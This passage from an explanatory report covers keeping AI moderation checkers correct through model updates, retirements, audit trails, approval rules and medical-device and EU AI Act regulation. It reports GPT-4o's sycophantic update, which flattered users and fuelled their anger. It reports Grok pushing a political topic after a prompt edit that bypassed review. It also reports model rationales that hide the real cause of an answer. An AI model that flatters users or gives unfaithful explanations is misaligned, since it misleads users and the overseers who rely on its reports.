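3. **Review.** A person who did not make the change has to approve it.
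4. **Shadow mode.** The new version judges a sample of live traffic alongside the old one, but its verdicts have no effect.
5. **Limited release.** The new version's verdicts take effect for part of the traffic.
6. **Full release or rollback.** If a regression appears, staff stop the release and keep or restore the previous snapshot.

Pal and colleagues test an update on different examples from the ones that prompted it. They keep near-duplicates, messages from related conversations and variants of one attack in the same set, so that the test doesn't contain close copies of the examples behind the update.

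In shadow mode, the marketplace could compare the two checkers on 100,000 real listings. If they disagreed on 1,200 listings, and 1,000 of those were kitchen knives that the new version allowed, most of the disagreement would be intended. The policy lead could check a sample of the knife listings and read all of the other 200. But comparing the versions doesn't show which one is wrong, and it misses mistakes they share. Pal and colleagues therefore have a stronger model judge the live examples without seeing the software's verdict. People then review the cases where the model and the software differ, plus a sample of those where they agree.

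The new model's confidence may not help much in choosing which disagreements to read first. Sheng and Lu tested this on small open models answering multiple-choice questions. Among questions the old model had answered correctly, ranking by the new model's confidence, lowest first, put a regression above another question 82% to 85% of the time. Across all questions, including those the old model got wrong, it did so 59% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A team watching live traffic faces the second case, because it doesn't know which of the old model's answers were right.

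Shadow mode also can't show how people will react. Some sellers will relist daggers as cookware, but only after the new version takes effect and they learn that kitchen knives are allowed. With a chatbot, the comparison is unreliable after the first reply, because the user's next message responds to what the old version wrote. A limited release can reveal these problems while they affect few people.

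Uber's snapshots are configuration files, so staff can restore one without redeploying the software that runs the model. After restoring its old checker, the marketplace would also have to recheck every listing the new version had approved. Pal and colleagues do not report how many bad updates each stage stopped, so their procedure is an example of careful practice but does not show how well the stages work.

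### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used several of these safeguards but still had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal in training. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier, shorter statement, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

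Before the release, the offline test results generally looked good. People also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small share of users and compares the results. OpenAI's own expert testers talked to the model too, and some said its behavior "felt" slightly off. None of them named flattery as the problem, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. No test in the release process measured flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results than to a few testers' unease, and released the update.

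The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training. A model that had learned to please users would tend to do well on it. The marketplace would make a similar mistake if it judged its checker by sellers' ratings, since dagger sellers will like a checker that allows daggers.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a quick way to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it had to proceed slowly enough to keep the service stable.

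OpenAI then promised to change its release process. Problems with a model's behavior, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release even if the evidence is only testers' impressions and the A/B test looks good. The company said it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The company's own accounts don't include the test results, so outsiders can't judge how clear the warning signs were.

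The testers' unease would have been harder to dismiss if someone had turned it into test cases. If the marketplace's policy lead feels that a new checker is "too relaxed about blades", the team could hold the release for a day while the lead collects 50 listings that might reveal the problem. The team can then run both the old and new versions on those listings and add any that the new version gets wrong to the golden set.

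## What happens to corrections when the base model is replaced

The marketplace decides when to release a new policy text or override rule, but the company that rents out the base model decides when to retire it. The policy lead may spend months correcting a checker until it can distinguish chef's knives from daggers, then have to replace its base model. Some of the corrections will still work with the new model, while others will be lost.

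### Why base models change

Anthropic retires old models to free computing capacity for new ones, according to its *Model deprecations*. In *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 post on its developer forum, OpenAI told customers that it was retiring a set of older models to improve reliability and simplify the choice of model.

Customers also switch models for reasons of their own. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) lists lower costs, faster answers, poor performance in a new language, and expansion into a region where the old model is unavailable. Casey, Roberts and colleagues work at Verint, a customer service software company, and have had to replace retired models about once a year.

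The providers promise different amounts of notice, and recent retirements have not always matched the general rule.

| Provider | Stated policy | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialized variants, and possibly only 2 weeks for previews | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: 3 months, ending January 14, 2027 |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days, ending January 22, 2027 |
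| Google | "Earliest" shutdown dates about a year after release (as of December 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 29 days, ending December 1, 2026 |

OpenAI can shorten its notice for safety or compliance reasons, but it did not say why GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got only three months' notice. Anthropic also publishes an earliest expected retirement date for each current model. For example, it does not expect to retire Claude Fable 5.2 before November 9, 2027. The dates in Google's *Gemini deprecations* worked similarly.

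The same model can have different retirement dates depending on which company hosts it. Microsoft sets the retirement date 18 months after launch for the generally available models it hosts, and Amazon sets its own dates for the Claude models on its Bedrock service. The marketplace therefore has to check the schedule of the company it rents from.

### A new model behind an old name

An application specifies which model to use by name. Some names refer to one fixed version and often include its date. Others are aliases, which the provider can point at a newer model. Google switched the alias "gemini-flash-latest" to Gemini 3 Flash Preview in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. An application that used the alias changed models twice, even if its code stayed the same.

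Naming a specific version gives more protection, though Google has also redirected requests that named one. On October 8, 2026, eight weeks after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash, it announced that requests for that model were going to Gemini 3.8 Flash. In September it had said the Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. But according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google announced on November 2 that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash from December 1.

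Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) argues that a silent reroute is worse than a shutdown, because a shutdown produces errors on the first day. A shutdown could stop all new listings on the marketplace until someone changed the model's name. After a reroute, the checker would keep working, but it might start approving daggers, and the policy lead might learn of this only from a buyer.

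Google did announce these reroutes. To catch an unannounced change, the marketplace could run the same few hundred listings every night and check whether more verdicts change than usual. Researchers have also developed ways to identify a model from its answers to trivial questions. A change in the verdicts doesn't prove that the provider replaced the model, since the cause could be a new default setting or a bug, as with Claude Code in spring 2026.

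### Retirements in open-source applications

In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied how applications respond when providers retire AI models or services. Kim searched the code-sharing site GitHub for commits (saved changes to a program's code) that mentioned a retired model or service together with words such as "migrate" or "shutdown", and found 22,555 from 2024 to 2026. Software matched 5,139 of these commits to retirements on the providers' official lists, and 3,933 of the matched commits concerned models or services that had already shut down.

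Two people independently labeled 300 of the matched commits. They judged only 62% to be moves away from a retired model. The rest mostly updated documentation or lists of models, or just mentioned a retired model's name. Kim used these labels to adjust the main estimates.

An estimated 82% of genuine migrations came after the shutdown date. The labelers counted 40% of these late migrations as repairs to a running application and 45% as planned changes with no reported fault. Many of the others were cleanup. Some projects may have been idle, or may have stopped using the model before anyone removed its name from the code, so the 82% figure doesn't measure how many applications broke.

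Keywords such as "404" or "broke" appeared in 41% of the matched commits. That figure includes commits that were not real migrations, so it only roughly indicates how often retirements cause failures. For breakage, the table uses the hand-checked labels.

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice for the retirements studied | 60–114 days | Often only an "earliest" date | Mostly 3–12 months |
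| Estimated share of migrations after shutdown | 89% | 64% | 66% |
| Late migrations that reported breakage | 63% | 29% | 19% |

Kim concludes that longer notice helps, and estimates that multiplying the notice period by 2.7 cuts the odds of a late migration by about three-quarters. When OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing its Assistants API, a service for building chatbots, only about 14% of migrations were late. But leaving that service meant rewriting code rather than changing a model name, which may also have made people plan ahead. Apart from this case, six months' notice looks only somewhat better than two. Between 59% and 97% of migrations were late for five OpenAI retirements with six to eight months' notice, compared with 79% to 97% for five Anthropic retirements with 60 to 76 days.

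In 8% of genuine migrations (14 of 180), the application had failed silently. Its code caught the error from the retired model and continued with an empty result, an apology or a made-up answer. One program for identifying dog breeds always returned "Golden Retriever". If the marketplace's code treated a failed request as "allow", every dagger would go on sale without triggering an alert.

### Changes that commits do not show

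A commit records what a programmer changed, so it can show that an application broke but not that a checker became slightly worse at recognizing combat knives. Developers on most projects in Kim's sample would not have noticed such a decline. Only 8% of the matched commits changed a prompt, and 4.5% mentioned a set of tests. The sample also leaves out private company code and projects that their owners abandoned after the shutdown.

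Xu and Wu, who ran three GPT models repeatedly to show how unreliable single runs are, also measured these subtler changes. Average scores rose on all three benchmarks from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but the newer model was reliably worse on 5.0% of the knowledge questions, 6.0% of the mathematics problems and 8.3% of the instruction-following tasks.

A new model can also score higher overall but lower in one profession's subject. On the knowledge benchmark, overall accuracy rose from 63.4% to 65.7%, while accuracy on the 57 medical questions fell from 71.3% to 68.1%. The next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 74.4% on those questions. With so few questions, the drop may not reflect medicine in general, but it shows why a hospital should run its own tests before upgrading.

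Some losses came from answer formatting. On the instruction-following tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 percentage points lower than GPT-5.5 when the checker required exact compliance, but the gap was 0.04 points when the checker ignored small formatting differences. Similarly, software that accepts only "allow" would reject "Verdict: allow".

### Tursio's rewritten prompts

Tursio sells software that turns plain-English questions into database queries, and each question triggers 33 calls to language models on average. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025), written by Tursio's staff, describes how the company twice had to replace the model behind its product. Tursio built the product on GPT-4-32k, which OpenAI retired with a year's notice. The company switched to GPT-4.5-preview, then to GPT-4.1 after OpenAI gave three months' notice that it was retiring GPT-4.5-preview.

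With the old prompts, GPT-4-32k had passed all of the company's tests. GPT-4.1 passed 98% and GPT-4.5-preview 97.3%. Both newer models misread a column named TIMES_LATE as a date or time. GPT-4.1 left out the sorting step when a question referred to the "last three months". GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added remarks such as "could not find", which the next part of the program couldn't read.

This was partly because GPT-4.1, according to OpenAI's guide, followed written instructions more closely than its predecessors and inferred less of what a prompt left unstated. Tursio's staff therefore added exact formatting rules and worked examples to their short prompts, and some prompts grew from a few lines to a page. GPT-4.1 passed every test with the new prompts.

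They also collected 110 questions, at three levels of difficulty, based on customers' queries, and developed a procedure for later model changes. They run the questions on the new model and use the provider's guide to rewrite the prompts behind any failures until every question passes. They then run the product's ordinary tests, and if one fails, they add similar questions to the collection and start again.

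Tripathi and colleagues report that the first migration took a couple of months and that their procedure reduces this to a couple of weeks. They don't separate the effect of the procedure from that of experience, and anyone would probably be faster the second time. The perfect score is also weak evidence, because they used the same tests to guide the rewriting.

### Verint's choice of a new model

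Casey and colleagues had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that uses a company's documents to answer questions from call-center staff and handles 5.3 million chats a month. They began with 11 models that had passed internal checks on privacy, licensing and cost. They first dropped two OpenAI models that could not reliably produce the required output format.

The team then compared the remaining models with the old one on correct answers, refusals to answer, speed and style. People graded a small sample, and a language model graded the rest. On the company's own test set, the automatic grader accepted about 90.5% of correct answers, but also 37.5% of wrong ones. The team assumed that each answer was equally likely to be right or wrong before grading, and calculated how much to trust each grade:

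- If the grader accepts an answer, the chance that it is correct is 0.905 / (0.905 + 0.375) ≈ 71%.
- If the grader rejects it, the chance is 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.625) ≈ 13%.

If the grader accepted 10 percentage points more of a new model's answers, this would count as a real improvement of only about 6 points, because 10 × (0.71 − 0.13) ≈ 6. The team also accounted for having estimated the grader's error rates from small samples. The table shows the estimated change in correct answers compared with Claude 3 Haiku, in percentage points, with 90% intervals in parentheses.

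| New model | Company's test set | Public test set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | +12.8 (6.5 to 19.9) | +8.2 (3.9 to 12.7) |
| Qwen3-32B | +9.8 (4.2 to 16.2) | +6.4 (2.7 to 10.3) |
| Nova 2 Lite | +4.9 (0.2 to 10.1) | +4.8 (0.7 to 9.0) |
| Nova Micro | −9.3 (−15.9 to −3.6) | −1.3 (−5.6 to 3.0) |

Claude 4.5 Haiku scored best, but it cost more and was not available in every region. Verint chose Qwen3-32B for most uses and Nova 2 Lite for those that involve files. Both did better than the old model with essentially the same prompt, although Qwen3-32B needed some examples of the output format.

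The team then tried to adapt the prompt to Nova 2 Lite and found no version that was clearly better overall. An automatic tool from Amazon lowered accuracy on the public test set by 3.3 points (0.1 to 6.6). Another optimizer raised accuracy by 8.0 points on the company's set but not on the public one. It also increased the share of the company's questions that the model declined to answer from 2.1% to 7.5%.

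Tursio had to rewrite its prompts and Verint hardly did, possibly because Tursio's prompts had left more for the model to infer. Tursio also wanted every test to pass, while Verint accepted a model if its average was good enough, so some of Verint's answers that used to be right may now be wrong. Other research that Kim cites found that prompts can lose a lot of accuracy when moved to a different model without adjustment. The marketplace should therefore test its old policy text on a new model before rewriting the text.

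### What survives in each store

The effect of a new base model on a correction depends on where the team stored it.

| Store | What survives | What the team has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Override rules on a listing's own fields | The rules and their effect | Look for rules the new model no longer needs |
| Override rules on facts a model extracts | The rules | Test the extraction again |
| Policy text | The wording | Test how the new model interprets it |
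| Case library that decides by vote | Everything, if the extractor and embedding model stay the same | Nothing until one of those changes |
| Case library that advises the model | The cases | Test whether the new model follows them |
| Adapter | The training examples | Train a new adapter |
| Direct weight edits | The list of corrected facts | Make the edits again or supply the facts another way |

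Override rules survive a change of base model better than other corrections do. The rule that blocks double-edged blades in cookware works the same way with any base model if the seller fills in the field for edges. If a model fills in that field instead, its replacement may label a serrated bread knife as double-edged, and the unchanged rule will block the knife.

A policy's text survives a change of model, but the technical settings used with it may not. Some teams steer a model by writing the first words of its reply. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells customers to remove these openings because the model doesn't support them. Anthropic has removed the "temperature" setting, which controls how much a model's answers vary, from the latest version of its interface. If the marketplace had used either technique to fix a problem with its checker, the fix would stop working,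 and requests that still relied on it could fail.

A voting case library doesn't depend on the base model, but it does depend on an embedding model, which the provider can also retire. Google shut down text-embedding-004 in January 2026, six weeks after announcing the shutdown. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini Embedding 2 in November, the final version produced the same embeddings, so customers could keep their stored ones. If a replacement produced different embeddings, the marketplace would have to re-encode its cases and set new thresholds.

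A team can't simply move an adapter to a new model, because training found the product BA that improves the outputs of one particular matrix W. If the new model's matrix has 5,120 columns instead of 4,096, the software can't add BA to it. If the sizes match, the addition works, but BA was trained to correct the old model's mistakes and may disturb weights that store something else in the new one. Direct edits have the same problem, because the software calculated them from the old model's internal signals. The closer the new model is to the old one, the more of the correction may carry over, but the team would have to measure that.

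Retraining from the saved examples is safer, if the provider still allows it. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models together with their base models. Its self-serve fine-tuning service is already closed to most new customers, and from January 6, 2027, existing customers can't start new training jobs either. A marketplace with an adapter on that service would then have to move its corrections to a prompt or case library, or train another provider's model. In Kim's sample, the 62 migrations of fine-tuned applications added a median of 693 lines of code, compared with 6 for applications that used only prompts.

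### Ways to keep corrections

The marketplace can pin its model, which means requesting a fixed version instead of an alias. The policy lead then has time to test each new version before using it, but only until the old one shuts down. In Kim's study, a pinned version was named as the cause of the problem in 6 of 118 migrations. OpenAI now includes shutdown dates in the model list that software can request, so a script could warn the marketplace months ahead. OpenAI may also sell some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

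Kim also looked at projects with an abstraction layer, software that makes it easier for an application to switch between models. These projects added a median of 20 lines, compared with 8 in projects without a layer, although Kim says the layer makes the fix smaller. They may have added more because they were larger. They were also no more likely to migrate before the shutdown, and 70% migrated after it.

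A team that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep it indefinitely, along with any adapters and edits. But the team has to pay for the hardware and maintain the system, and it gets no improvements unless it changes models anyway. Casey and colleagues excluded some models because hosting them outside the United States would have cost too much. Open weights make most sense for a checker that depends heavily on an adapter. If most of the corrections are in a policy text, moving them to a new model is probably cheaper than maintaining a server.

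The marketplace should store each correction in a form that doesn't depend on any particular model: the full listing, the right verdict, the expert's reason and the policy in force at the time. An engineer can turn this record into a test, a training example or a precedent. A note like "Added a sentence to the prompt to fix daggers" is much less useful, because the sentence may not work on the next model. The marketplace should also keep these records on its own systems, because a vendor may shut down the service that holds them. OpenAI, for example, set November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for its services for storing reusable prompts and running tests.

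Before switching, the team can test the new model on every past correction, after updating any verdicts that the policy has since changed. If the marketplace has 2,000 corrections and the new model gets 1,900 right, the policy lead can start with the 100 failures. The corrections cover only the old model's mistakes, so the team also needs the golden set to catch new errors on easy cases such as garden chairs.

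### Old fixes that hold back a better model

A correction can also cause new errors if it stays in place after the model that needed it is replaced. Suppose the old checker often missed daggers, so the policy lead added "If in doubt, block anything with a blade" to the prompt. The old model applied this loosely. A new model that recognizes daggers but follows instructions more literally, as GPT-4.1 did, might start blocking pencil sharpeners because they contain blades.

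An override rule can become harmful when the base model is replaced, even if the rule stays the same. Suppose that each month sellers list ten daggers disguised as cookware and four double-edged grapefruit knives. The old model allows eight of the daggers and all four grapefruit knives, so a rule against double-edged blades prevents eight errors and causes four. If the new model allows only one of the daggers and still allows all four grapefruit knives, the same rule prevents one error and causes four.

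The three migration studies don't measure how often this happens, but the marketplace can find out by testing the new model with all the old fixes and then removing them one at a time, as Anthropic did with the lines of Claude Code's prompt. It should rerun the tests after each removal, because two rules may block the same dagger. Either rule would then seem unnecessary while the other was in place, but removing both would allow the dagger to be sold again.

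The policy lead should keep decisions about what sellers may offer even if removing them changes no test results. A new model may happen to allow kitchen knives because most shops sell them, but the marketplace still has to state that it allows them, or the next model may block them again. Once the new model can tell stage swords from real ones, the policy lead can delete a sentence that exists only because an old model confused them.

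## Records of changes and authority to make them

Before deleting a sentence that only an old model needed, the policy lead has to find out why someone added it. A colleague who has since left may have written it to clear up a confusion about stage swords, or to carry out a decision that still stands. The reason is kept in an audit trail, a time-ordered record of who changed what, why and with whose approval, stored in a way that reveals tampering. The marketplace also needs this record to explain a past verdict to a seller, a court or a regulator.

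### Reconstructing one past verdict

The team needs a record of each verdict and of the system that produced it. Suppose a seller complains in August that the checker blocked a listing for a chef's knife on May 12. Since then the marketplace has edited its policy text four times and replaced the base model, so running the listing again would show only what the current checker does.

The verdict's record holds the listing as the checker received it, the time, the result, any override rules that applied, any stored cases used in the vote, and the number of the configuration in use. The configuration record gives the exact version of the base model, any adapter, the standing instructions and policy text, the override rules, the case library with its embedding model and thresholds, and the run-time settings. Thousands of verdicts share one configuration, so the team has to store it only once.

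Some of this information is easy to lose. The seller may have rewritten the listing since May, so the marketplace has to keep its own copy. When the policy lead relabels a stored case, the library must keep the old label and the date of the change, or the team will later find a case labeled "allow" that appears to have counted toward a decision to block. If the application requests its model by an alias, the record should include the version that produced the answer, if the provider reports it. During a limited release, two configurations are in use at once, so the date alone isn't enough to identify which one was used to judge the knife.

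### A sample entry for the knife change

The entry for the knife decision might look like this.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| **Entry and type** | 4817, change to a live configuration |
| **Time** | May 12, 2026, 14:05 UTC |
| **Made by** | Policy lead, from a personal account |
| **Part changed** | Policy text, version 31 to version 32 |
| **Old wording** | "Block any listing that offers a knife." |
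| **New wording** | The same, plus: "Allow a knife if the title or description presents it as a tool for preparing food." |
| **Reason** | Change of policy, not repair of an error. Sellers may now offer kitchen knives. Combat knives remain banned. |
| **Applies to** | All new listings, and knives blocked since April 1 after a recheck |
| **Related changes** | Removed the override rule that blocked "knife" in titles. Relabeled 40 test listings. |
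| **Unchanged** | Base model, settings and case library, with their version numbers |
| **Tests** | Allows 38 of 40 kitchen knives. 5 regressions among 960 other listings, none of them daggers. |
| **Approval** | Entry 4816, by the head of policy at 13:40, on condition that the lead reads all allowed knife listings for two weeks |
| **Version to restore** | Configuration 211 |
| **Previous hash, own hash** | 9c41…, e07b… |

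The checker blocked the seller's knife at 9:20, almost five hours before version 32 took effect, so it had correctly applied the policy in force at the time. The team should recheck the listing but doesn't have to look for a fault. Whoever next prunes the prompt will also be able to see from the stated reason that the new sentence records a policy decision.

### A log that reveals tampering

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a general design for such records. In one invented example, a health system discovers delays in following up abnormal test results. In many of these cases, the doctor had used an AI assistant that drafts visit notes. To investigate, safety staff would need to know which version and prompt templates were active, how often doctors accepted drafts with few edits, and who approved the wider rollout.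 These details are often scattered across vendor documents, record-system settings, tracking tools and email.

The design collects these details with emitters, small pieces of code that automatically log training runs, test results, deployments, changes to a live configuration, rollbacks and incidents. People also add entries, including approvals, risk waivers and attestations. An approval authorizes something, such as a dataset or a wider release. A risk waiver permits a departure from the usual controls for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a signed-off statement, for example that a dataset's license allows the planned use. Each of these entries records the person responsible, the reason, what it covers, any conditions and the supporting documents.

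A hash chain connects the entries. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and changing one letter of the text produces a completely different code. Each entry's code also depends on the one before it:

current hash = SHA-256(content of this entry + previous hash)

Suppose someone later replaces the approver's name in entry 4816. When an auditor recalculates the codes, the result for 4816 won't match the stored code. If the forger has replaced the stored code too, the new one won't match the "previous hash" in entry 4817. To hide the edit, the forger would have to recalculate the codes in every later entry.

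Someone who can rewrite the whole file could alter an entry and recalculate all the later hashes, because the calculation uses no secret. They could also delete the most recent entries, since no later entry refers to them. Ojewale and colleagues therefore suggest digital signatures, or regularly depositing a hash with an outside timestamping service. The marketplace could send its latest hash to an outside auditor every evening. None of these measures would detect an entry that was false when it was written, or a change that nobody logged.

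The researchers built a small open-source Python library as a prototype. One component records training runs, another records requests to a live model, and a command-line tool collects approvals, waivers and attestations from people. A verification program recalculates the chain and reports the first mismatch. By default the log can hold hashes of requests in place of their text, which protects privacy. A hash can confirm that a listing is the one the checker saw, but it can't restore a listing that the marketplace has deleted.

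The prototype covers only part of the design and leaves encryption and access control to its users. Ojewale and colleagues describe the extra work for engineers as modest, but they didn't measure it, and no auditor or company tried the system on a real dispute. They also warn that a busy application can produce millions of entries and that employers could misuse detailed logs to monitor staff. A policy lead would probably want a form in the editing tool instead of a command line.

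Renting a model leaves another gap in the records because the provider may refuse to share its logs. The design therefore lets the provider publish a signed reference with the model's version and a few other facts. Without that reference, the marketplace can record which model name it requested and the response it received, but can't prove what happened in between.

### A stated rationale and the cause of a verdict

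Many checkers write a short rationale with each verdict, but storing it as the explanation can be misleading because the rationale is just another output of the model. A rationale written after the verdict can't have caused it. Even a rationale written first, which may influence the verdict, can leave out something that mattered more.

Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), which Ojewale and colleagues cite. They arranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern.

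Suppose the checker blocks a listing for a boning knife, with the explanation that it "presents the item as a weapon". The real cause could be the brand name, "Commando". The team can test this by running the listing several times with and without the brand name, changing nothing else. If the listing is blocked only when the name is included, the name caused the block. The test needs the full configuration from the audit trail and a base model that the provider hasn't retired, so it is best done soon after a complaint.

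Decisions made by override rules or by votes among stored cases are easier to explain. Ordinary program code carries out these steps, so if a rule replaced the model's verdict, or stored cases settled the result by three votes to one, the record of that step shows what caused the result.

The trail as a whole has a similar limit. Ojewale and colleagues point out that a record of the order of events doesn't show that one caused another. For example, the trail can show that complaints about blocked knives rose the day after version 32 went live, but the provider may have changed something the same night that also could explain the rise.

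### Who may change what

A record of approvals is useful only if the marketplace has decided who may approve what. The policy lead will stop making small corrections if every edit needs a committee's approval, but if the lead can release any change alone, one careless sentence can allow daggers to be sold. The table shows one way to divide the authority.

| Change | Who proposes it | Who approves it before release |
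|---|---|---|
| Add or relabel a single case | Any trained reviewer | Nobody, but the policy lead checks a sample each week |
| Clarify the policy text, or add a narrow exception, without changing what sellers may offer | Policy lead | Nobody, if the tests pass and few verdicts change |
| Change what sellers may offer | Policy lead | Head of policy, plus a lawyer for regulated goods |
| Replace the base model, adapter or embedding model | Engineer | Policy lead and a second engineer |
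| Block a dangerous product immediately | Whoever is on duty | Nobody, but the policy lead reviews it within a day |
| Change these rules, or who has access | Head of policy | Someone outside the team |

Who can approve a change depends on how many listings it affects and how easily the team can undo the harm. The wording of an edit is a poor guide to either. For example, rewording the exception to "is listed as cookware" looks like a clarification but would let disguised daggers through. Before the editing tool lets the lead release an edit alone, it should run the old and new wording on recent listings. It should count daggers separately, because even three newly allowed daggers are too many.

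Approvers also need domain knowledge. An engineer can confirm that the tests ran but may not notice that the policy now covers machetes. The person who approves a policy change should read the new sentence and a sample of the listings whose verdicts it would change.

In an emergency, someone has to act first, as OpenAI's staff did when they rewrote ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce its flattery. For the marketplace, the emergency power should normally cover only blocking listings, because the team can restore a wrongly blocked listing but can't recover a dagger that a buyer has already received. An emergency change should also expire after, say, 72 hours unless somebody approves it. Otherwise a rule written in a hurry can stay in force for years. The waiver in Ojewale and colleagues' design suits this purpose because it records the reason and the end date.

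### The edit to Grok's system prompt

A review process works only if nobody can get around it, as the AI company xAI found in May 2025. Its chatbot Grok answers users' posts on the social network X. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, someone changed Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then made statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa and kept returning to the subject, as Engadget reported in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

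xAI said the edit violated its policies, and that whoever made it had circumvented the existing review process for prompt changes. The company did not disclose who that was, as Neowin noted in *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). The Decoder (2025) pointed out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized prompt change in February, when, as Engadget recalled, Grok briefly censored certain sources.

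xAI had a rule that prompt changes needed review, but at least one person could change the live prompt without it. The company promised to add more checks to prevent this, have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems miss, and publish the prompts on GitHub. Publishing them lets outsiders criticize the official text, but it doesn't prove that the live bot uses that text, because somebody who can edit the live prompt directly can leave the public copy unchanged.

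xAI could state the time of the edit, so it evidently had some record of it. But outsiders have only the company's account, and can't tell whether the record also identified the person or whether an alarm went off. The marketplace could prevent a similar edit by having the checker load its policy text only from the store that holds approved versions, and by giving no personal account permission to write to the live prompt. A program could also compare the hash of the live text with the latest approved one every few minutes. That would catch an edit that got past the first two measures, whatever the hour.

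### Planned changes to medical devices

Some products need a regulator's approval as well as the organization's own. In the United States, the maker of a medical device needs authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it, and some later changes require a new application. This process is better suited to a device like a pacemaker than to a model that its maker wants to retrain every year.

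The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) offers makers of AI devices a way to get future changes approved in advance. The maker submits a plan with its application. If the FDA authorizes the device, the maker can carry out the changes in the plan without applying again for each one. The plan has three parts:

- The **description of modifications** lists the planned changes.
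- The **modification protocol** sets out how the maker will develop, test and release them.
- The **impact assessment** weighs their benefits and risks, and how the maker will reduce the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that flags strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the new version finds at least as many strokes as the old one in a fixed set of tests. If the new version passes, the company can release it directly to hospitals. Changing the software to flag tumors too would be outside the plan.

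A plan should include only a few specific changes that the maker can verify, according to the law firm King & Spalding's description of the FDA's 2024 draft guidance for devices in general. The plan becomes part of the device's authorization, and it doesn't change the usual tests for when a modification needs a new application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the final guidance for AI devices also explains when a modification still needs a new application.

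The plan belongs to the manufacturer, so a neurologist who finds that the software misses small strokes can report the misses but has no authority under the plan to change the device. A manufacturer that expects such reports could, for example, describe in the plan how it will collect neurologists' corrections, check them and retrain on them.

### Logging and modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. These include safety-related AI in certain regulated products and systems for listed purposes in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement. The marketplace's checker probably falls outside both groups, but a tool that ranks job applicants belongs to the second.

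The Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists the fields a log must contain only for certain biometric systems. It doesn't require a hash chain or the name of the person who approved a prompt edit, so a compliant log might still not be enough to answer the August complaint. Organizations that use a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months, according to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, but disputes over a hiring decision can easily last longer.

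A substantial modification is a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. *Article 43.4* requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with the same user. The provider of a hiring tool can do this assessment itself, so "new approval" may mean new work and documents without any regulator's permission.

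Providers benefit from declaring changes early, as they do with the FDA's plans. *Recital 128* explains that a system may keep learning after launch if the provider determined the changes in advance and assessed them at the start.

The hard cases lie between routine updates and new purposes. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank's paper that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, imagines a retailer with a tool for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs. The HR department starts using the tool for internal promotions, feeds it attendance data and adds analysis of applicants' videos. If the initial assessment did not anticipate all this, it is likely to be a substantial modification. The paper finds the answer less clear if the retailer only does one of the following:

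- extends the tool to all its job openings
- retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications
- changes the scoring weights through the vendor's own settings page
- receives an update in which the vendor has replaced the base model

Whether a change triggers the rule depends largely on what the first assessment covered. CERRE also lists revised system prompts and reconfigured filters among the changes that can alter a system's risks, so an expert who edits only text may still trigger it. If the expert's organization substantially modifies a vendor's high-risk system, the organization legally becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. A company also becomes the provider if it uses a general-purpose chatbot to build a tool for filtering applicants, because the new purpose makes the system high-risk.

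An approved update to one system can also cause errors in another. In another of the paper's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery and a second to monitor patients afterward. The second raises the alarm earlier for patients whom the first rated high-risk. A planned update to the first system changes its ratings, so the second may miss patients who are getting worse, even though it has not itself been changed. An audit trail for the second system should therefore include the version of the first.

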